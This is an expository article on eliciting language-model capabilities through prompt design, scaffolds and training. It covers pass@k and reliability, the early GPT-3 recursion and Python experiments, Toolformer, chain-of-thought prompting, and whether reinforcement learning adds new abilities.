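# Eliciting capabilities from language models through prompt design

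## What a prompt can add to a language model

Capability elicitation means getting a language model to show an ability that it does not show by default. The easiest way is to write a better prompt, which is the text a model receives before it starts to write. Other ways are to give the model tools, let it try many times and keep the best attempt, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Researchers often call the resulting abilities "latent", meaning that the model already had them but ordinary prompting did not bring them out, though not everyone accepts that description.

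The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* estimates that the gains from elicitation techniques are equivalent to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A tester who prompts carelessly may therefore report that a model is much less capable than it is with skilled prompting. A prompt can also contain so much of the solution that the model gets credit for its user's work. These errors have been a problem in testing language models from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

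### How a model continues text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. Apart from the randomness of the draw, the result depends on the tokens so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights then stay fixed, so a prompt affects the output only by changing the text that the model continues.

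Developers first train a language model only to predict text, using huge amounts of it. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given an arithmetic question, it may produce the answer or three more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person could continue a text, not just the ways one particular person would. They argue that a good prompt must fit the continuation its writer wants and be inconsistent with those the writer doesn't want.

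Post-training comes later and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The familiar chat assistants are post-trained models. They need less careful prompting than base models, but their output still depends on the prompt.

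Reynolds and McDonell measured how much a prompt's wording can matter by testing GPT-3 on French-to-English translation. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One version of GPT-3 scored 18.7 when they reproduced the prompt format from OpenAI's paper, without examples. The same model, with no further training, scored 33.3 when the prompt held only the label "French:", the sentence to translate and the label "English:". Adding one worked example to this simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model continued the example as if it were part of a story.

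Adding two tokens to the start of a reply can make a base model much more accurate. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every reply with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by the word "Okay". Its single-try accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%, and that training had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since with some other openings the model wrote about twice as much and still scored worse than with no fixed opening.

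The training data seems to explain this, since 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of training began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller sample of that data and retrained the model. Replies that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the edit.

### From predicting text to doing work

A model that only produces text can still use programs if other software runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A program around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. If the model responds with a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model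 again. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the model is always continuing a transcript of the work so far. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the transcript may outgrow the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. The scaffold then has to replace the transcript with something shorter.

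One arithmetic puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once, with the four operations and brackets. It is harder than it looks, and a model that has to answer at once may well fail. If a scaffold runs the model in a loop, the model can first write a short program that tries every combination. The scaffold runs the program and adds its output, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), to the prompt, and the model repeats it as the answer. The model still only predicts text, while the scaffold handles execution and storage.

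### Four things a prompt can supply

Prompts for that puzzle could differ in length and tone, but the more useful difference is in what they hand over.

| What the prompt supplies | An example for the puzzle |
|---|---|
| A statement of the task | "Use 3, 3, 8 and 8 once each, with +, −, ×, ÷ and brackets, to make 24." |
| A demand for effort | "Think hard, and check your answer before you give it." |
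| A procedure to follow | "Combine two numbers, write down what you have left, and repeat. If you don't reach 24, go back and change a choice." |
| Knowledge or hints about the answer | "Start with 8 ÷ 3." |

A poorly stated task can make a model's failure look just like a lack of ability. If a prompt for a number puzzle omits the rule that each number must be used once, 3 × 8 = 24 may be a correct answer to the puzzle as stated but not to the one intended. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) formalize this point in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. Purely for analysis, they divide a prompted model into an interpreter that infers the task from the words and a solver that carries it out. They prove that if the interface carries too little information to tell the tasks in a family apart, some error remains however good the solver is. In their example, patients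 rate their pain from 1 to 10, and two patients with different needs can give the same number.

Worked examples are hard to classify because they can help a model in different ways. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, warns that it is misleading to say a model "learns" from them, since they may only specify a task whose skills were already in the training data. But an example that includes the steps of its solution also gives the model a procedure, and one that is similar enough to the test problem gives it a hint about the solution.

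A demand for effort can also give the model information. "Don't stop until you find the solution" implies that a solution exists, which is not otherwise known if the problem is unsolved. Prescribing a procedure can make results worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that, past a certain level of ability, detailed structure in a prompt can interfere with reasoning the model already does well, so a good prompt for GPT-4o may not be a good one for GPT-5.

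Hints make it hardest to tell how much of a solution came from the model and how much from the prompt. The puzzle has fourteen possible first moves, counting subtraction and division in both orders, and only 8 ÷ 3 leads to the answer. The three-word hint in the table rules out the other thirteen. A prompt can even contain the whole solution, so that the model only has to copy it.

### Where was the ability?

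When a prompted model succeeds, researchers usually attribute the ability to the model, to the prompt, or to the two together.

Reynolds and McDonell hold that a prompt draws on an ability the model already has. A few sentence pairs can't teach anyone French, so a prompt that improves translation must be locating a task that the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. From twenty likely openings, they chose the one after which the model's repeated answers agreed most often, and they used it for every problem. They chose it without looking at any correct answers, so it could hardly have contained solutions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reaches a similar result by changing only how a program draws text from a base model. Without further training, the base model does about as well on single attempts as it does after reinforcement learning.

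Many researchers take the same view of post-training. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a prominent idea is that reinforcement learning mainly makes successful behaviour more likely when the base model could already produce it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model pretrained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct mistakes, and a short period of post-training later failed to teach it this skill. The same work notes, however, that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a base model does.

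A more sceptical view is that the person writing the prompts supplies part of the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued this in Communications of the ACM in 2023. He drew a comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to small movements by its questioners. A person who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until it appears may be steering, perhaps unintentionally, a model that only guesses. Kambhampati would ask who or what writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge of the problem or only urge the model to think harder.

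His wider claim, that language models don't really reason or plan, rested on tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current models. The questions are still useful. They count against some demonstrations, but not against the "Okay" result, where the human contributed only a word with no mathematics in it.

The remaining answer is that only the whole system has the ability. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific research by agents, concludes that scientific capability comes from the interaction between a model and its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

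It is uncertain how far such gaps generalise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares switching harnesses with rerunning the same one. On its set of hard tasks, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. It found real harness effects, but which harness did better depended on the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to scores across many benchmarks and finds that the choice of language model moves the score over a range about 5.2 times as wide as the choice of harness does. Both papers compare working harnesses with each other, though, and without any harness the program that solves the 24 puzzle would not run.

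The three answers are compatible, and the best one can depend on the prompt. If the model solves the puzzle from the bare statement, it is natural to credit the model, but if the prompt contains "Start with 8 ÷ 3", the prompt's author has taken the hardest step. Researchers can test which answer fits with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and runs the rest again.

### Being able to do it and doing it reliably

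All of this assumes that a model either has an ability or lacks it. In practice, the same model with the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds with chance p each time and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02), the chance that k = 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so pass@50 is about 64%.

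*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them with 100 samples per problem. Putting the average of 0.288 into the formula would predict nearly 100% for 100 samples, which is too high because the average doesn't account for differences between problems. For three problems printed in the paper, the chances of success per sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, success is almost certain on the second problem but only about 39% likely on the third.

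Nobody observes p directly, either. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. This is the share of all possible batches of k that contain a correct sample. For 4 correct samples out of 200 and k = 50, this share is 69%, while the simple formula gives 64% using the observed rate of 0.02. The simple formula gives too low a result on average when it uses an estimated rate.

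Pass@k requires a way to recognise the right attempt. A further-trained version of Codex reached 77.5% with 100 samples when the researchers used automatic tests to choose among them, but 44.5% when they picked the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model.

Failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model that fails all 128 attempts at a question could still have a success chance of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence, which is slightly more than the 2% in the example above. The cutoff for counting a question as within a model's reach is partly a convention. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) requires p to exceed a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Some threshold is necessary because a program that typed at random would also have a non-zero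 chance of printing the answer.

The choice of k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem, can reverse a ranking. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with a few attempts but fell behind them with tens or hundreds. This fits the idea that such training often makes existing successes more frequent, perhaps while making rarer ones even less frequent.

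Reliability, unlike pass@k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by about 9 percentage points on a single attempt (66.50% to 57.37%), but by about 30 points when every attempt had to succeed (47.53% to 17.60%).

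Which figure matters depends on the use. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to be right every time. One success in fifty attempts may be enough for a mathematician who can check proofs, or for an attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked.

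## GPT-3 prompted to plan, write code and use the results, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 came without a scaffold, so users who wanted it to work in several steps or use a program's output had to pass the results along by hand. In 2020 one user passed results between two copies of the model, and in 2022 another passed them between the model and Python. Because a person did this step, it is fairly easy to tell what the prompt, the model and the user each contributed.

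### Summing a list with two copies of GPT-3

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means solving a problem by reducing it to a smaller version of itself. To sum a list this way, one takes off the first item (the head), adds it to a running total and repeats the process on the remaining items (the tail):

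sum(list, total) = sum(tail, total + head), and sum(empty list, total) = total

The writer, whom Reynolds and McDonell name as Zachary Robertson, began by asking GPT-3 for the method in a question-and-answer dialogue. Its first explanation started with an empty list. When Robertson asked how to select an item from an empty list, GPT-3 answered that the program would crash. Its second explanation described a loop with a running total, which was roughly correct except that it added the total to itself. GPT-3's next suggestion was to cut the list in half. Robertson objected that the pieces would depend on the length of the list and that the model's memory was poor, and GPT-3 suggested thirds instead.

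Robertson pointed out that the method needed only one item at a time, and soon afterwards wrote out the whole step: split off the first digit, add it to the result, and return the result with the rest of the list. GPT-3 had contributed the running total and the idea of going through the list from index 0, but Robertson chose which of its suggestions to keep and combined them.

The next stage ran the same GPT-3 model in two browser tabs, each with a different prompt. One prompt contained examples of taking the head off a list, and the other, examples of adding a number to a total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the first instance returned each head and tail in turn, while the second produced the totals 9, 12, 16 and the correct answer, 21. Robertson discarded two non-answers and sampled again. Robertson also had to move the numbers between the tabs by hand and decide when the list was finished.

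The adding instance at first gave 0 + 4 as 5, and Robertson corrected it. It also had trouble with larger numbers. It gave 455 + 38 as 483, with a note that it had remembered to carry, and Robertson supplied the right answer, 493. It then got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, but gave 115 + 23 as 1241. One likely reason is that GPT-3 doesn't receive numbers as separate digits. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* suggests that whatever method of addition the model learned therefore probably doesn't work digit by digit, in which case a lesson about carrying wouldn't help much.

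One commenter on the post worried that the most popular demonstrations would be those that best hid the human's work in the context, but thought only a little of that was happening here. That seems to understate Robertson's part. Robertson knew the correct sums, typed some of them into the prompt, and wrote most of the follow-up questions, though GPT-3 occasionally completed one itself. Another reader pasted in the same opening question and got a recommendation to use a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson answered that a user has to respond to a poor reply and give the model more information, and admitted almost quitting several times.

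The post is weak evidence that GPT-3 could plan. It is better evidence that GPT-3 could take the first item from a short list and add small numbers, and that it did the list task more accurately in a separate short prompt than in the middle of the long planning conversation.

### Python by copy and paste

On 10 September 2022, Riley Goodside (2022) posted a prompt on Twitter that began "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". Hugging Face's *Description of LLM Math* preserves a version of it. This version tells the model that it can do basic sums and has an impressive memory, but can't do any calculation that a human couldn't do mentally. It adds that the model has an "annoying tendency" to make up precise wrong answers, and that it is now connected to Python. For a hard question, the model should write code, which "we" will take care of, and for an easy one it should simply answer.

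Goodside connected the model to Python by hand, pasting its code into a Python session and pasting the results back. In October Goodside published a longer prompt called "You are GPT-3", which *You are GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes as handling arithmetic, operations on text and Wikipedia lookups. The prompt used IPython, an interactive form of Python that numbers each command and its result, starting with "In [1]:" and "Out[1]:".

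The labels create a problem. A model that has seen many such sessions will predict that a command is followed by a result, and it will write one. Goodside prevented this with a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the interface halt generation as soon as the model produces it. The stop sequence here was "Out[". For the question "What is 37593 * 67?", which comes from the Hugging Face copy, the whole process would run like this:

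1. Goodside gives the model the instructions followed by the question.
2. The model continues the text with a command, 37593 * 67.
3. It begins the next line with "Out[", and the interface stops it there.
4. Goodside pastes the command into IPython, which computes 2518731.
5. Goodside adds that number to the end of the text, labelled as the output, and runs the model again.
6. The model continues from the longer text and gives 2518731 as its answer.

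The model could also write another command at step 6 if the question needed one. Without the stop sequence, it would continue past step 3 and make up a number, probably about the right length but wrong, then repeat it in its answer. Since the stop sequence is a setting of the interface, someone who copied only the prompt text would get a much worse result.

Goodside acknowledged that the October examples were mildly cherry-picked and that the prompt was easy to stump, so the examples show that the method could work but not how often. In the September thread, Goodside wrote that the idea was not new, except perhaps for using an instruction instead of fine-tuning a model. Goodside also warned people to run the code only in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, because the prompt would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked".

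The same method worked with other sources of text. Goodside suggested having the model choose a keyword, passing the matching Wikipedia article to another instance of GPT-3, and putting that instance's answer back into the first prompt. A version that used Google results began by telling the model that it was the future and that it had to find out whether the singer Harry Styles was single.

The AI researcher Sergey Karayev automated the copying two days later. The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python* reports that he linked GPT-3 to a Python interpreter in the cloud, so that it could do exact arithmetic and fetch current stock prices. Karayev credited the idea to Goodside and to Amjad Masad, who had written a similar program. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, called it a "nice step towards neurosymbolic" systems, which use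 exact rules for what a neural network can't do reliably. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, soon offered the method to any programmer. Its *llm_math* acknowledges borrowing heavily from Masad's code. An early version printed Python's result as the answer without running the model a second time. By then software did all the work that Goodside had done by hand, and programs such as AutoGPT soon applied a similar loop to open-ended goals.

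### Neither experiment used the plain base model

Goodside used text-davinci-002, which had already been through post-training, so these experiments don't show what a base model can do with a good prompt. A copy of OpenAI's model list, *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), describes the model's training as supervised fine-tuning. The prompt told the model "You are GPT-3", but OpenAI later classed it as GPT-3.5.

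The September prompt is an instruction, and OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. A base model given a page of rules might plausibly continue with another rule. Goodside's results therefore can't show that GPT-3 would have used Python on request before post-training, though it might have done so after seeing a few examples.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted several models to solve word problems by writing Python. This worked better than reasoning in words for text-davinci-002, but worse for text-davinci-001, an earlier model that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Post-training alone therefore wasn't enough for a model to benefit from writing code. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each model could write code.

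Robertson's experiment was closer to the original GPT-3, but it ran inside AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. In *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, tra38 quotes the game's makers as saying that they had fine-tuned the model on text adventures and gave it only about the last 1,000 tokens of the conversation, half of what GPT-3 could take. They also used the older GPT-2 to generate the first output after any custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. The short memory that Robertson complained of was therefore partly due to the game's token limit, and the first reply in some of these dialogues may have come from GPT-2.

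### What Python added

Python clearly did the multiplication in Goodside's demonstrations, but it is less clear how much this helped, because asking for code might also have improved the model's reasoning. Gao and colleagues tested this with a later version of Codex on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also made a harder set, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits.

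| What the model did | What calculated the result | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | The model | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Wrote out its reasoning in words | The model | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Wrote Python and predicted its output | The model | 23.2% | Not reported |
| Wrote Python for an interpreter to run | Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The last two rows come close to an ablation of the interpreter. The prompts were similar, and accuracy fell by almost 49 percentage points when the model had to work out the result of its own code. Asking for Python therefore helped little unless something ran it. But this comparison exaggerates the interpreter's value, since the same model got 65.6% with no code. Compared with using no code, running Python added about 6 points on the ordinary problems, where half the numbers lie between 0 and 8, and 38 points on problems with large numbers. The researchers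 also compared 25 pairs of worded solutions, with and without a large number, and found nearly identical reasoning in 16. In those cases the model mostly set up the right calculation but got the result wrong.

The model's role was to turn an English question into a program, and it needed readable examples to do this. When the researchers replaced variable names such as "money_left" in the prompt with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%.

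Goodside's prompt gave the model a rule for when to use Python and a description of its own weaknesses. Codex always wrote code in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but Goodside's model had to apply the rule and judge whether a question was hard. Because the prompt contained nothing about the answer to any new question, it was a much cleaner demonstration than Robertson's, where the human supplied most of the plan and corrected the sums.

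### From the prompt into the weights

Developers had trained models to use tools before Goodside's prompts, but mostly with many human annotations or for one kind of task. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a model to decide when to call a tool. They prompted GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion weights, with a few examples of text that contained calls to a tool, such as a calculator or search engine. The model then inserted its own calls into a large collection of web text, and a program ran them.

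Most of these calls were useless, so the researchers needed a filter. They measured the model's loss on the words after each call, which is higher the worse the model predicts them. They kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. In a sentence which states that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the result of 400 ÷ 1400 makes "29%" easier to predict, so a call to the calculator can survive. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls.

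The finished model, Toolformer, needs no instructions about tools. When it writes the symbol that comes before a result, the program halts it, runs the tool, inserts the output and lets it continue, as with Goodside's stop sequence. Toolformer scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% on three sets of mathematical word problems, compared with 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% with tool calls disabled. The original GPT-3, about 25 times as large, did little better than Toolformer without tools.

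Toolformer also gives some evidence about base models. GPT-J could write useful tool calls after seeing only a few examples, but it rarely did. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls to the calculator. Training made useful calls frequent, with help from a rule that started a call whenever the symbol for one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. On one set of questions, this rule raised the share with a tool call from 8.5% to 100%, which suggests that much of the decision to use a tool still came from the rule rather than the model.

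Developers now usually train this ability into a model before release. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* marks the chain descended from Goodside's prompt as deprecated and recommends the tool calling built into current models. In its example, the program gives the model a short description of a calculator and asks it to divide 551368 by 82. The model returns a structured request for that calculation without needing to be told that it can't do maths.

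Robertson's division of labour has developed similarly. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts a model in a Python session that stores the user's text as a variable. The model writes code that splits the text and calls fresh model instances on the pieces, so a program now moves the results around. On a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58.0 with this setup, in which the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces.

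Human advice on how to divide a problem still helped. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursive calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also included hints on how to break the problems up. On the mathematical problems in that set, recursion without hints reduced the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%. But a model can also learn some of this skill through fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28%.

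Training may also explain why separate instances help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained some models to solve each subproblem in a fresh context and others to write everything in one long sequence. Given enough data, both kinds did well on problems like those in training, but the models that used one long sequence failed on somewhat longer problems. They had learned shortcuts such as copying a nearby number that happened to match the answer, and a context containing only the subproblem has no such number to copy.

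## Step-by-step reasoning: supplied by the prompt or already in the model?

A few months before Goodside connected GPT-3 to Python, researchers found that models did much better on word problems, even without tools, if they wrote out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called a chain of thought. Researchers first got models to write these steps by putting worked examples in the prompt, and soon afterwards by adding a single sentence.

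### Worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved word problems before the one they wanted a model to solve. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution gave the steps (2 cans of 3 balls is 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11) as well as the answer. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

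On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, prompts containing examples with worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with examples that gave only answers. These models received the same prompt, so the prompt can't have supplied the whole ability.

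The steps were usually sound when the answer was right. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and found that only two had reached the answer by coincidence. The gain also did not depend on one person's writing style. Worked examples written by three different people all beat examples without steps by a wide margin, as did solutions taken from GSM8K's training set. But all of these examples showed the model how to solve similar problems.

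### One sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples from the prompt and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." Once the model had written its reasoning, a program added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and ran the model again to get a final number. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, the model in Goodside's demonstrations, but they also tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights.

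| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | PaLM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 93.0% | 48.7% | 56.9% |

The sentence achieved most of what the worked examples did, but its wording mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. A sentence about splitting the problem into steps, which Reynolds and McDonell had suggested a year earlier, scored 72.2%.

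Some of the improvements on other tests came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but changing only the phrase that asks for the final answer raised it to 54.3%. On MultiArith, the same change raised accuracy only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so format explains little of the gain there. The sentence made no clear difference on arithmetic problems that needed only one or two steps.

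This is strong evidence of a latent capability. The sentence is the same for every problem and contains no numbers, so it can't include any part of a solution. Kojima and colleagues picked it as the best of sixteen candidates, but choosing among sixteen sentences can't convey the answers to a whole test. Robertson had read GPT-3's replies and steered it, but nobody did that here. Training to follow instructions doesn't explain the result, since the original GPT-3 and PaLM also improved without such training.

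### Extra computation and imitation

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation. To test whether the extra computation alone was enough to improve answers, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, with one dot for each character of the equation that the problem required. The models did about as badly as with ordinary examples. They also did no better when they wrote their reasoning after the answer, which suggests that they used the steps to reach the answer when the reasoning came first.

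The rows of dots were short, so this is a limited test. Wang and colleagues ran a better test with their "Okay" opening, cutting off all responses at the same number of tokens. The opening still helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. This suggests that extra computation isn't sufficient, though it may be necessary.

The other possibility is that the model imitates worked solutions in its training text, where phrases like "step by step" often come before careful reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the training data as they had in their "chicken" experiment, this time replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose". When told to "Think duck duck goose", the model trained on the edited data scored 17% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 6% without the edit. When told to "Think step by step", it scored 15% with the edited data. These scores are low because the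 training run was much shorter than the released model's, but they show that an instruction can be effective because of an association in the training data, whatever its words mean.

An ability learned by imitating worked solutions is still real if the model can use it to solve new problems. But a model can also copy the look of a solution without solving the problem. When Wang and colleagues made Olmo begin with "Problem", one response restated the task and listed steps but never calculated anything. Responses with this opening scored 6.3%.

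### Reasoning without the instruction

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, started step-by-step reasoning by changing a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The experiment had four steps:

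1. They gave the model 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning.
2. They found the features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts.
3. They raised these features one at a time and kept those that made the answers more accurate.
4. On new questions, they asked for a direct answer and raised the chosen feature at the first token only.

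Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it scored when asked to reason step by step. Its responses averaged 83 tokens, compared with 234 with the step-by-step prompt. The other five models improved by 25 to 66 percentage points. Features chosen on arithmetic also raised scores on a set of logic puzzles in five of the six models.

The feature might have been responding to the look of step-by-step text. To test this, He and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but without any calculation. The feature was less active under this prompt than when the model simply answered. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly, although they don't mention steps. This is good evidence against the formatting explanation, though the feature could still be responding to whether the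 prompt allows intermediate working.

They also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while asking it to reason step by step. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but its responses became slightly longer. Suppressing so many features at every token may have damaged the model in other ways, so this result is harder to interpret.

A step-by-step instruction is therefore one of several ways to start the reasoning. But all six models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would have the same ability.

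### What reinforcement learning adds

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding correct final answers or code that passes tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. It compared models' pass@k before and after training.

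The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem the trained model solved.

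Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it. On this view, it does roughly what a good prompt does, only more reliably. By contrast, they found that a model trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, performed well above its base model even with many attempts.

### How much guessing can explain

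A high pass@k doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because random guessing also succeeds given enough tries. On a multiple-choice question with four options, sixteen random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. With 256 guesses, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%, and with 1,024 guesses it is 64%.

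*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems with the small model Qwen3-4B. The top row of the table shows the expected score from random guessing.

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |

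The base model does far better than guessing at every k, but it catches up with the trained model only between k = 64 and k = 256, where guessing matters most. If every further attempt at the still unsolved problems were a random guess, the base model would gain about 10 points over this range and the trained model about 8, compared with their actual gains of 18 and 10. Guessing could account for more than half of the base model's gain and most of the trained model's. Real models don't guess at random, and guesses that favour plausible numbers would succeed more often.

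Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On the AIME, the same was true for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

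These checks make it hard to dismiss the whole result as guessing, though the AIME sample is tiny. A sound solution that appears once in hundreds of attempts shows that the model can produce it, but not that a prompt could make it do so regularly, which is what elicitation usually means.

### Cases where training added an ability

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that a model could not do at all before training. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

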